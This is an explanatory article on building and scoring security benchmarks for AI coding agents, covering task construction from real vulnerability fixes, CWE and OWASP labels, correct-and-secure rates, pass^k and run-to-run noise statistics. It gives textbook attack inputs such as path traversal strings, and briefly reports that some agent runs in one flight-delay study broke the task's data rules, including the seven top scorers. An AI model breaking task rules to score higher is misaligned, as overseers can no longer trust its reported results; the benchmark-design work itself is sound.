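# Designing security benchmarks for AI coding agents: categories, difficulty levels and repeated runs

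## How a security benchmark for coding agents works

A coding agent is a language model inside a program, called a harness, that lets it read files, run commands and edit code until it signals that the job is done. Well-known harnesses include Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands. The same model can do better in one harness than in another, so a score applies to the model and harness together. A security benchmark for coding agents is a fixed set of programming tasks, each chosen because a known kind of mistake would leave the finished software open to attack. After the agent does the tasks, tests check whether its code works and whether a particular attack on it succeeds.

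Trying a new feature can show that it works, but not whether an attacker could exploit it. Security benchmarks for coding agents are meant to test for this. How well a score measures an agent's reliability depends on how the designers built, sorted and graded the tasks, and how many times the agent tried each one.

### One task from start to finish

A music site written in Python might have a function that receives a song's name from a visitor's browser, finds the file in the folder `/var/songs` and sends it back. The obvious way to write it is to add the name to the end of the folder path and open the result. This works for every song on the site, but it also lets a visitor request `../../etc/passwd`. Each `../` means "one folder up", so the path leads out of the songs folder, and the function returns the machine's list of user accounts. This flaw is called path traversal. A few lines of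 code can fix it by checking where the path leads and refusing anything outside the folder.

To build a task, a benchmark designer looks for a real project in which a developer introduced a vulnerability and later fixed it. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks from open-source Python projects. ("Vibe coding" means describing software in plain language and accepting what the agent writes with little review.) The researchers start with a commit, a recorded change to a project, that fixed a known vulnerability. They take the version just before that commit and have an agent delete the whole feature that contained the flaw. The reference solution averages 175 lines, in projects that average 236,000 lines.

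A second agent writes the request from the vulnerable version of the code, so that the wording can't reveal anything about the repair. It describes only what the feature should do. For the music site, the request might be "add an endpoint that streams the named song from the songs directory". A third agent then tries to match each line of the repaired code to something in the request. If a line goes beyond the request, the process starts again with more code removed. The request never mentions security, but in their main runs Zhao and colleagues added a light, general reminder to consider it.

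The tests come from the project's own developers. When developers fix a vulnerability, they often add a test that would have caught it. SusVibes uses these as security tests and the project's older tests of the feature as functional tests. An average task has about 67 functional tests and 3.5 security tests. Before accepting a task, Zhao and colleagues ran the tests on three versions of the project. The version with the feature's code removed had to fail, and the repaired version had to pass everything. The old vulnerable version had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests. This last condition matters most because it confirms that the security tests catch the flaw and that the functional tests would have missed it. They also read every security test and rewrote those tied to the original developer's repair, because other equally safe solutions would have failed them.

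*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (LSCBench; Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes one attempt at a task. The model Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a deleted Java file that imports archives, from a specification that required parsing each archive entry as YAML, a text format for structured data. It read eleven other files, wrote a 207-line class and compiled the project. It also wrote its own tests, which it expanded from 27 checks to 33 after finding and fixing a bug with corrupt archives. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden security tests because it used the default YAML loader, which lets tags in an uploaded file determine which classes the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the library's safe loader instead and passed both sets of tests.

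Wu and colleagues kept the tests and the fix out of the agent's working environment, removed the project's history and cut off the network, so Kimi-K3 could not have looked up the answer.

### CWE, CVE and the OWASP Top 10

Benchmarks sort their tasks using existing security labels. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, is a public catalogue of types of mistake. Path traversal is CWE-22. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) entry records one specific vulnerability in one specific product. If the music site's software were a published package, its vulnerability could get its own CVE number, and the entry would list CWE-22 as the type.

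The OWASP Top 10 is coarser than the CWE catalogue. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) sorts 248 of the catalogue's 968 CWEs into ten categories. Path traversal belongs to the top category, Broken Access Control. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A01:2025* lists that category's 40 members.

One flaw can fit several CWE entries. MITRE's catalogue is a tree, and *CWE-22* has narrower entries beneath it, including CWE-23 for relative paths that use `../` and CWE-36 for absolute paths such as `/usr/local/bin`. The music site's flaw is both CWE-22 and CWE-23, and one could also argue for CWE-200 (exposure of sensitive information) or CWE-284 (improper access control). In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) find five CWEs, from improper input validation to integer wraparound, in a few lines of C that read how many items a shopping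 list should hold and allocate memory for them. OWASP acknowledges that different testers may choose different CWEs for the same common vulnerability.

Overlap between categories matters when a benchmark reports results by category. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) uses 13 CWEs that were meant not to overlap. Yet in its file-search task, the share of working programs with path traversal equals the share with improper access control under each of three prompts (22%, 26% and 7%). The same attack seems to have been counted under both CWEs. *BaxBench* calls the number of CWEs an imperfect indicator of coverage. OWASP codes can also cause confusion because they change between editions. Injection was A03 in 2021 and is now A05, but *BaxBench*'s table cites the 2025 list and still files SQL injection under A03.

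None of these labels measures how hard a flaw is to avoid. Severity is how much harm a vulnerability could do, and it varies even within one CWE. According to MITRE's entry for path traversal, for example, an attacker may be able to read a file or to overwrite a program and so run their own code. Difficulty is how unlikely an agent is to succeed at the task. BaxBench's results show that severity and difficulty don't always match. SQL injection, in which a visitor's text becomes part of a database command, was among the top three on MITRE's 2024 list of the most dangerous weaknesses. But in eleven of the twelve BaxBench scenarios where it could arise, it appeared in at most 3% of the working programs. Failing to clean up text before writing it to a log is not on MITRE's list of 25, yet practically every working program had this flaw in the one scenario that tests for it.

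BaxBench also has a song downloader much like the one above. When the prompt didn't mention security, 73% of the working versions allowed path traversal. A general reminder to follow good security practice reduced that to 53%, and a prompt that named the possible flaws reduced it to 8%. The more specific prompts made the flaw easier to avoid but no less severe, since a stolen password file does the same damage in all three cases.

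### Why secure code must also work

Wu and colleagues point out that an attempt which implements nothing passes every security test. For example, a download function that answers every request with an error never leaks a file. The paper's control runs rule out the simplest case, because the untouched project had to fail both sets of tests. But that project, with code missing, may fail only because it doesn't start, while a stub that starts and refuses every request can still pass the security tests.

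The main result is usually the correct-and-secure rate, which is the share of all tasks in which the code passes both the functional and the security tests. *SecRepoBench* (Shen, Dilgren and colleagues, 2026) reports this rate alongside the share of tasks in which the code passes the security test, whether or not it works. Its 318 tasks each require filling in the missing part of a function in a C or C++ project. GPT-5 without an agent harness passed the security test on 61.3% of tasks and both kinds of test on 39.3%, so on 22% of tasks its code passed the security test but failed the functional tests.

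The correct-and-secure rate has a weakness of its own, which the same data bring out:

| GPT-5 on SecRepoBench | Functional tests | Security test | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an agent harness | 54.1% | 61.3% | 39.3% |
| In OpenHands | 79.6% | 66.0% | 51.3% |

The combined rate rose by 12 points, mostly because more of the code worked. Shen and colleagues say the same of their agents generally. The share of working solutions that were also secure (the last column divided by the first) fell from 73% to 64%. The extra tasks GPT-5 solved inside OpenHands may be ones where the flaw is harder to avoid, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that it wrote less secure code on comparable tasks. Zhao and colleagues deal with this by comparing agents only on tasks that every agent got working, which is fairer but leaves fewer tasks to compare.

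The names are a nuisance. In SusVibes, "SecPass" means the correct-and-secure rate, while in LSCBench the same word means the security tests alone.

### Running an attack, scanning the code, asking a model

The most direct way to test whether code is insecure is to attack it. One BaxBench task is a calculator service that receives an expression such as `1 + 2*3` and returns the answer. The easiest solution in Python is to pass the text to `eval`, which runs it as code. The benchmark sends input that contains a system command, then checks for the command's output in the reply or for a file that the command should have created. Either one proves that the code is insecure. If both are missing, the code may still be vulnerable to other attacks, so Vero and colleagues describe their scores as an upper bound on the code's real security.

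Static analysis means scanning code without running it. CodeQL, GitHub's scanner, checks Python code for 153 security properties in one of its standard suites. A scanner can in principle analyse paths through a program that no test reaches, and nobody has to write an attack for each task. But Vero and colleagues cite studies that found false alarms and missed flaws, with detection rates that vary widely by language, framework and type of vulnerability. Defences against path traversal can be hard to judge by reading the code. One of MITRE's examples of bad code removes only the first `../`, so `../../../etc/passwd` still gets through. Another accepts any path that begins with `/safe_dir/`, including `/safe_dir/../important.dat`. Running an attack with those strings shows whether the code blocks them.

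A language model can also read the code and judge whether it is secure. This method is easy to extend to new kinds of flaw, but the verdict depends on the model's ability and the wording of its prompt. For that reason, *SECODEPLT* (2024), a benchmark that both runs tests and applies static rules, calls model judgement especially imprecise.

Executable tests are not automatically better, though. LSCBench took most of its vulnerabilities from an earlier collection, CVE-Factory, and LSCBench's security experts found that many of CVE-Factory's tests inspected the source text instead of the program's behaviour. In some cases a candidate could pass by adding the right comment. Wu and colleagues had the tests rewritten. They then pasted the lines of the repair into the vulnerable code as comments and required the result to fail, a check that any benchmark could use.

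### Scores from one attempt and from several

An agent that repeats a task under the same settings may write safe code on one run and unsafe code on the next, a variation called run-to-run noise. Three measures summarize repeated attempts, each averaged over all tasks. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Success can mean passing only the functional tests or passing both functional and security tests, and the second definition is the one that matters for security.

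Suppose an agent has made n attempts at a task and c of them passed. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. The estimates for that task are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction in the upper formula is the share of possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt failed. The lower formula gives the share in which every attempt passed.

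If an agent passes a task in 2 of 4 attempts, its pass@1 is 1/2. There are six ways to pick two of the four attempts. One pair contains both failures, one contains both successes, and the other four contain one of each. At least one attempt succeeds in five of the six pairs, so pass@2 is 5/6. Both attempts succeed in one pair, so pass^2 is 1/6.

Counting pairs gives an unbiased estimate of pass^2, which here is 1/6. Squaring the observed success rate of 1/2 gives 1/4 instead, and this method overestimates pass^2 on average. If the agent's true chance of success on each attempt is p, the squared success rate from n independent attempts averages p² + p(1 − p)/n, which is more than p² unless p is 0 or 1. With p = 1/2 and four attempts, that average is 0.31, while the true value is 0.25.

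For reliability, the choice of measure matters more than the choice of estimator. Two agents can both score 50% on pass@1 even if one always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest, while the other has an even chance on every task.

| | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds always or never | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Even chance on every task | 50% | 75% | 25% |

A benchmark that runs each task once cannot distinguish these two agents. The more common repeated measure, pass@k, counts a task as passed if any of k runs succeeds, which is generous for security. It suits functional correctness because a user can try several versions of a feature and keep the one that works, but ordinary use doesn't reveal which version is free of the vulnerability. For someone who will repeatedly accept whatever the agent produces, the more relevant measure is pass^k, which requires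 all k runs to succeed.

### From Copilot to agents

This line of work goes back to 2021, when Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool then in technical preview. They wrote 89 short, unfinished programs, each of which a naive completion could make vulnerable, and requested up to 25 suggestions for each. About 40% of the resulting 1,689 programs were vulnerable. Path traversal flaws appeared in 17 of 18 completions when the task was to open a user's chosen file from a safe directory in C, and in 5 of 23 for a Python image handler.

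CodeQL did most of the grading, and the researchers read the code themselves where it could not. They checked each program only for the one CWE it was written to provoke, and assumed unfinished code was safe when they could not tell. The 40% figure therefore, if anything, understates how many of these completions were vulnerable. They ran no functional tests, so updating a database record when the prompt called for deleting it did not affect Copilot's result.

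BaxBench combined tests of correctness and security in early 2025. Vero and colleagues wrote 28 scenarios, each describing a small web service, and paired each with 14 programming frameworks in six languages, for a total of 392 tasks. Every test and attack uses the service's public interface or inspects its stored data, so the same tests work for all 14 versions of a scenario. To find attacks, the team started with a list of suspected vulnerabilities and extended it by studying solutions written by people and by GPT-4o. Each scenario exposes an average of 3.3 CWEs. OpenAI's o1 produced working programs for 60% of the tasks, but no model at the time produced programs that were both correct and secure for more than 35%. Attacks succeeded against around half of each model's working programs. The figure of 392 somewhat overstates how broadly the benchmark samples real software, because the 14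 versions of a scenario share their logic and possible flaws.

BaxBench tested models rather than agents, and each model wrote a new program in a single reply. Later benchmarks put the agent inside an existing project, where it has to navigate the code and can compile and test what it writes. The security flaws in these benchmarks come from mistakes that developers really made, and the missing section of code that the agent has to write has grown.

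| Benchmark | Tasks | Starting point | Languages | How it detects a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot study (2021) | 89 | An unfinished snippet | Python, C, Verilog | CodeQL and manual reading |
| BaxBench (2025) | 392 | A description of a web service | Six | Attacks written by experts |
| SusVibes (2025) | 186 | A project without one feature | Python | Developers' tests, reviewed by hand |
| SecRepoBench (2026) | 318 | A project without part of one function | C, C++ | Inputs that crashed the original |
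| LSCBench (2026) | 450 | A project without a function, a file or a source tree | Seven | Attacks on the running program |

Tasks drawn from real projects, unlike invented ones, may contain code the model saw in training. Shen and colleagues found that in some cases a model reproduced the developers' version exactly, but they saw no more cases after renaming a variable in each task.

Later benchmarks have tended to repeat each task fewer times. Pearce et al. generated up to 25 completions per program. BaxBench took ten solutions per task from most models, but only one from the reasoning models, which were too slow and expensive to run more often. SecRepoBench and SusVibes report pass@1, and LSCBench gives each agent one attempt per task. Wu et al. and Zhao et al. defend pass@1 by arguing that a vibe coder expects the first answer to work. That describes the user fairly, but it doesn't show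 whether the same agent would introduce the same vulnerability on a second attempt.

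## How much identical runs differ, and how many are needed

To find out how much of a score is luck, researchers have to give the same agent the same tasks many times. The main studies of this kind tested ordinary coding rather than security, but their statistics apply to any test that an agent either passes or fails.

### Ten runs of the same agent

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from open-source projects on GitHub. The agent edits the project to resolve each issue, and unit tests determine whether it succeeded. The researchers tested three models in two harnesses at two temperatures (a control on randomness, explained below) and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

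Within a setting, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym harness averaged 23.9% at its usual temperature, but its runs ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%, so a published score from a single run could have been 2.5 points above or below the average. The gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of runs, so the standard deviation, roughly a run's typical distance from the average, is a better measure of noise. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points across settings, with a median of 1.5. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time.

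Some score differences are far too large to be noise. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in a minimal harness called nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym. But an improvement of 2 or 3 points could easily be noise if each agent was run only once.

All three models trail the current leaders, but newer models' scores also vary between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark built on 32 web applications, repeated its whole evaluation three times with recent Anthropic and OpenAI models. The standard deviation of the grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, so the 0.001 gap between the last two models' grades is much smaller than the variation between runs. These standard deviations are rough estimates because each comes from only three runs.

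### Why temperature 0 is not deterministic

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the temperature controls how often it picks one that isn't the likeliest. At temperature 0 it always takes the likeliest, so the same input ought to produce the same output. Yet the standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues measured at temperature 0 ran from 1.0 to 1.8 points. None of the six combinations of model and harness varied less at temperature 0 than at its usual setting. (Ten runs are too few to show that temperature 0 makes the noise worse.)

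The main cause is rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters slightly. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. A model does a huge number of these additions for each token, and their order can depend on the type of chip and on how many other requests the server handles in the same batch. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

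Once two runs differ by one token, they tend to keep diverging, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to change how Django, a web framework, handles pages of results. The runs matched for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task. Runs usually first differ within the first few percent of their tokens. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first difference came at token 5 at the usual temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0.

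An agent's results also depend on factors outside the model. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists tool errors, time limits, retries and unstable replies from external services.

Lowering the temperature can also change the score itself. DeepSWE-preview's score in nano-agent fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature 0. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the lower setting is the one under study.

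### How many tasks are borderline

Run-to-run noise comes entirely from borderline tasks, which the same agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Pass@5 minus pass^5 gives their observed share, because it counts the tasks on which five attempts include at least one success and at least one failure. Bjarnason and colleagues report these figures for two of their agents:

| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | Mixed results in five attempts |
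|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 37.4% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 27.1% |

DeepSWE-preview solves about a third of the tasks on a typical run (pass@1), but it solves fewer than half that many on all five attempts (pass^5). Devstral-2 is more consistent, but its score still drops 14 percentage points from pass@1 to pass^5.

The share of borderline tasks varies widely between benchmarks. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), Zhou, Wen and colleagues gave 16 models 99 recent programming puzzles from the website LeetCode, five times each. The models wrote each solution in a single reply, without a harness, and on average only 20% of the puzzles had mixed results. The share was much higher in AgentLens, a benchmark of everyday Java work in which a second language model plays the user. In *AgentLens* (2026), Podivilov,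 Lomshakov and colleagues ran the model GLM-5.1 five times on 16 scenarios, each with a neutral and a rude user. Of the 32 resulting test points, 15 passed the automatic checks every time, one failed every time and 16 had mixed results. Those 16 are half of the benchmark, although the paper describes them as a small set.

Even so, the headline score of AgentLens varied little, averaging 67.28 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 0.94. The score is the mean of six measures, five of which are a language model's ratings of the session. The sixth, a set of automatic checks, is the only one that resembles a security test, and it accounted for 60.5% of the headline score's variance.

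### The error of a score from N tasks and R runs

Let p_i be the agent's chance of passing task i on one attempt. The variance of one pass-or-fail result is p_i(1 − p_i). This is zero for a task that the agent always or never passes, and largest, at 1/4, when its chance is even. Averaging R independent attempts divides the variance by R. Averaging over N tasks then divides the mean of these variances by N. If the tasks stay the same, there is no other source of error:

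run-to-run variance = mean[p_i(1 − p_i)] / (N·R)

But a benchmark holds only some of the tasks it could have held. If its designers had drawn N other tasks from the same source, the p_i would have been different, and the average of N independent draws has variance Var(p_i)/N. Run-to-run noise averages out to zero whichever tasks the designers draw, so it is uncorrelated with this task-sampling error, and the two variances add:

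variance of the score = Var(p_i)/N + mean[p_i(1 − p_i)] / (N·R)

Miller gives the same decomposition, which follows from the law of total variance. The number of runs appears only in the second term, so more runs can't reduce the first.

Take a benchmark of 200 tasks, of which an agent always passes 30, never passes 130 and passes 40 half the time. Its expected score is (30 + 20)/200, or 25%. The mean of p_i(1 − p_i) is 40 × 0.25/200 = 0.05. The mean of p_i² is (30 + 40 × 0.25)/200 = 0.2, so Var(p_i) is 0.2 − 0.25² = 0.1375. The square roots of the variances, in percentage points, are:

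| | Attempts | Run-to-run noise | Task-sampling error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, one run | 200 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| 200 tasks, ten runs | 2,000 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 400 tasks, one run | 400 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

Ten runs cut the run-to-run noise by two-thirds but the total error by only 13%. Doubling the number of tasks does much more for the total, with a fifth as many attempts. (The third row assumes that the new tasks have the same mix of difficulty.)

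For a single run with expected score s, the two variances always add up to s(1 − s)/N, which here is 0.25 × 0.75/200. Readers can therefore estimate the total error of a published single-run score, but one run doesn't show how that error divides between the two sources. An agent that always passes 50 tasks and always fails the other 150 also scores 25% with a total error of 3.1 points, but has no run-to-run noise. If it instead had a 25% chance of passing each task, all 3.1 points would be run-to-run noise.

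The example is close to what Zhou and colleagues measured. Their models also passed or failed about 80% of the problems consistently, and unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's confidence interval by 14%, the same as here, and the noisiest model's by 23%. Repetition may narrow the interval more for agents. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks means that run-to-run noise makes up about half the variance of a single run, so unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by nearly 30%. AgentLens has a steady headline number, but the same formula applied to its 32 test points gives a run-to-run noise of about 6 points in the pass rate on the automatic checks.

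A common mistake is to treat every attempt as a separate task. Ten runs of 200 tasks would then count as 2,000 independent results, with an error of 1.0 point. That is far too small for the total error, which is 2.7 points, and twice the run-to-run noise, which is 0.5. On their own data, Zhou and colleagues found that intervals calculated this way were about half as wide as they should be for new problems and about twice as wide as they should be for the same problems. Mustahsan and colleagues include the formula for this calculation among their recommendations, although the intervals in their tables are much too wide to have come from it.

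### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. It equals Var(p_i) / (Var(p_i) + mean[p_i(1 − p_i)]), which is 0.73 in the example. A value of 1 means the agent gets the same result on every run of a given task, and 0 means all tasks are equally hard for it.

Mustahsan and colleagues measured this correlation with 64 attempts per question on two benchmarks for research assistants: GAIA, which requires reasoning and tool use, and FRAMES, which requires combining several documents. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES. GPT-4o had the lowest, on GAIA's 26 hardest questions, where it answered 6.6% correctly. GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly with a correlation of 0.63, and the researchers conclude that it was more consistent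 as well as more capable.

The published variances don't support the claim about consistency. They imply a mean p_i(1 − p_i) of about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's answers to the same question varied more. GPT-5's intraclass correlation was higher because its success rate differed more between questions, while GPT-4o failed nearly all of them. A very weak agent can therefore have a low intraclass correlation even though it fails consistently. For a security benchmark, pass^k is easier to interpret.

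### When each error matters

Suppose a company changes its coding agent's prompt and wants to know whether the agent now does better on a particular set of tasks. Only run-to-run noise matters, because the tasks are the same before and after. If the company instead wants to know how often the agent will write secure code in other, similar projects, it needs the total error. More runs help a great deal in the first case but only a little in the second.

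For a fixed set of tasks, a power analysis gives the number of runs needed. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference between two agents, each agent needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ²

runs. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With the median σ of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point gain takes 36. Halving the difference quadruples the runs. With their noisiest agent, a 1-point gain would take 51 runs, and with their quietest only 8. A 5-point gain takes two or three runs at most. These numbers leave out task-sampling error, so even 36 runs can't show that a 1-point gain would hold on other tasks.

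Whether to pay for more runs or more tasks depends on what each costs. With a fixed number of attempts, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend using as many different tasks as possible, which is right if the tasks already exist. But a new security task may need an expert to write and check an attack. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs per task as the square root of (mean[p_i(1 − p_i)]/Var(p_i)) × (cost of a new task/cost of an attempt). In the 200-task example, this comes to six runs per task if a new task costs as much as 100 attempts.

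### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Two agents that take the same test share its easy and hard tasks. If the benchmark happens to contain many hard ones, both scores fall, and the difference between them changes much less. A paired comparison uses this by subtracting the results task by task. The variance of the difference is then

Var(a_i − b_i)/N + (mean[a_i(1 − a_i)] + mean[b_i(1 − b_i)]) / (N·R)

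where a_i and b_i are the two agents' chances on task i. An analysis that ignores the pairing puts Var(a_i) + Var(b_i) in the first term, which is larger whenever the agents tend to find the same tasks hard.

Suppose a second agent matches the one in the 200-task example, except that it always passes 10 of the tasks that the first never passes. It scores 30%, a lead of 5 points. The error of that lead, in points, is:

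| | One run each | Ten runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the pairing | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Paired by task | 2.7 | 1.7 |

By the usual standard, a lead has to be about twice its error to count as real, and only the paired comparison with ten runs meets that standard. Repeating runs helps a paired comparison more than it helps a single score, because pairing removes most of the task-sampling error. Most of the remaining error is run-to-run noise, which more runs can reduce.

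Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that run-to-run noise usually exceeds task-sampling error in paired comparisons, across many benchmarks and pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, two typical models that solve about half must differ by 11 points before an unpaired comparison of single runs can separate them. Pairing reduces that to 8 points, and pairing and averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4. This is compatible with the modest gains Zhou and colleagues found from repetition, because their 14% applies to one model's score, while Wang's figures apply to the difference between two models' scores.

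If each agent has run only once, McNemar's test compares the number of tasks that only the first agent passed with the number that only the second passed. In the example, the stronger agent would on average pass 20 tasks that the weaker one fails, and fail 10 that the weaker one passes. The test statistic is (|20 − 10| − 1)²/(20 + 10) = 2.7, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Other researchers need the result for each task to run this test, so a leaderboard that shows only totals isn't enough.

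The systems being compared must also receive exactly the same tasks. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes dropping a planned paired comparison because one of the two systems would have received an altered copy of the project. In another experiment, one configuration led by 0.054 across five tasks, largely because of a 0.300 lead on one task. After three runs of each configuration, the overall lead was 0.0035 and the lead on that task was zero. Jarmak recommends at least three runs, mainly so that one lucky run can't decide the result.

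### One task, 52 times

A team choosing an agent for its own work may have one task rather than hundreds. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied this case in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. Their agents had to improve a program that predicts which US flights will leave late. The researchers scored the result on a million flights that no agent had seen, using AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above one that left on time. They tested two models in each of three harnesses, with 52 runs per combination.

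Scores varied more between runs of the same harness and model than between the averages of the six combinations. The typical standard deviation between runs was 0.0107, while the best and worst averages were 0.0095 apart. When two harnesses were compared using the same model and three runs each, the weaker harness came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. Telling the harnesses apart reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model.

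Variation between identical runs makes agents hard to rank, but it also lets a user get a better result by making a few attempts and choosing the best. Comparing medians, the best of three attempts scored 0.0081 higher than a single attempt, which is nearly the gap between the best and worst combinations. The best of ten was 0.0136 higher.

This works because the agents and their users had a second file of flights with known outcomes, and scores on it ranked the runs in almost the same order as scores on the hidden flights. Security tasks usually lack a comparable score, because ordinary use doesn't reveal which version is safe. Even when a reliable score is available, the top result can be misleading. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, including the seven with the highest scores, so the researchers excluded rule-breaking runs before choosing the best.

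The study covers one task with a continuous score, so its run counts don't apply to a benchmark of several hundred pass-or-fail tasks.

### Applying this to security benchmarks

The correct-and-secure rate is a share of tasks passed, so the variance formula applies to it unchanged, but the amount of noise may differ from that in ordinary coding. If an agent's code works on only half its attempts but is vulnerable every time, the task always fails and adds no noise. If the code always works but the agent picks the safe library function only half the time, the task passes on half its attempts and adds the most noise a task can. Only repeated runs on security tasks can show how common each case is. A few such runs exist, including a ten-run check on SusVibes and the four attempts per task in CWE-bench, a benchmark of finding and repairing flaws.

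When a benchmark divides its tasks into categories, each category's score has a much larger error than the overall score. At a score of 25%, the total error is 3.1 points for one run of 200 tasks and 9.7 points for one run of a 20-task category. Two categories of that size, both with a true rate of 25%, will often score 10 or 15 points apart.

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, but related tasks provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller found that the correct standard error on MGSM, which repeats 250 maths questions in several languages, was 1.9 times the one calculated as if all the questions were independent. BaxBench similarly has 14 versions of each scenario. For a model that scores 35% in one run, the standard error is between 2.4 points, if all 392 tasks are independent, and 9.0 points, if the versions of a scenario always pass or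 fail together.

Many security tasks come from vulnerabilities that developers noticed, repaired and recorded, so the tasks are not a random sample of programming work. Task-sampling error measures how much the score might change with other tasks chosen in the same way, but it does not account for kinds of flaw that this method never selects.

Passing every attempt at a single task is weak evidence that an agent reliably writes secure code for that task. An agent that writes vulnerable code on 26% of its attempts still has about a 5% chance of passing ten times in a row. An agent that fails 45% of the time has about the same chance of passing five times in a row.

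## A.S.E: four vulnerability types and a score for consistency

A benchmark can use repeated runs to reward a model for getting the same result each time. *A.S.E* (AI Code Generation Security Evaluation), by Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025), is a benchmark from Tencent and several universities. It runs every task three times, and agreement between the runs counts for 10% of the overall score. The conference version, published in July 2026 (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), has the same models, formulas and scores but explains the weights more fully.

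### Forty projects and 120 tasks

A.S.E started with more than 100,000 CVE entries and narrowed them to common web vulnerabilities in active or popular projects. It then ran static analysis tools and kept a vulnerability only if an alert fell on the lines that developers had changed to fix it. That left 199 candidates, which security experts cut to 40. The filter makes automatic grading possible, but it also excludes any flaw that the tools can't detect.

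For each project, the experts removed the vulnerable code, which had a median length of 18 lines and a maximum of 415. The model receives the file without this code, a description of what the missing code should do, the project's README and some related files found by keyword search. It replies with a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add. The model had no harness, so the published scores measure models rather than coding agents.

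To make memorized code less useful, Lian and colleagues added 80 variants of the original tasks. They renamed variables and functions, swapped in equivalent library calls and rearranged the code without changing what it does. The 120 tasks cover four types of vulnerability:

| Type | Tasks | Share | Original projects | Secure patches, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 35 | 29.2% | 14 | 36% |
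| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 32 | 26.7% | 10 | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 30 | 25.0% | 10 | 59% |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 23 | 19.2% | 6 | 78% |

In cross-site scripting, an attacker's script runs in another visitor's browser. In command injection, a visitor's text becomes part of an operating system command. The last two columns are calculated from Lian and colleagues' percentages for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the originals and the variants.

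These 120 tasks are not independent observations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote secure patches in 33% of runs on the original SQL injection tasks and 38% on their variants. The rates for path traversal were 13% and 14%. Lian and colleagues take the similarity as a sign that the models hadn't simply memorized the originals. But the rates would also be similar if each variant tested nearly the same thing as its original, in which case the benchmark has closer to 40 independent tasks than 120. The problem is worst for command injection, where 23 tasks come from six projects. The leaderboard weights the four vulnerability types equally, so those six projects determine a quarter of every model's score.

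### Quality without functional tests

A.S.E's "quality" score is the share of runs in which the patch applies to the project and passes syntax and other basic static checks. It doesn't include functional tests, so it can't show that most models produce "correct and useful code", as Lian and colleagues say they do.

To test security, the experts wrote a rule for each CVE to run in a static analysis tool, either CodeQL or Joern. Each rule lists where a visitor's input enters the program and where it could do harm, and the tool searches for a route between them. A patch counts as secure if the tool raises fewer alerts than it did on the vulnerable version, so fixing one of two unsafe queries could be enough. A patch that filled the gap with a function that does nothing could also get full marks for both quality and security.

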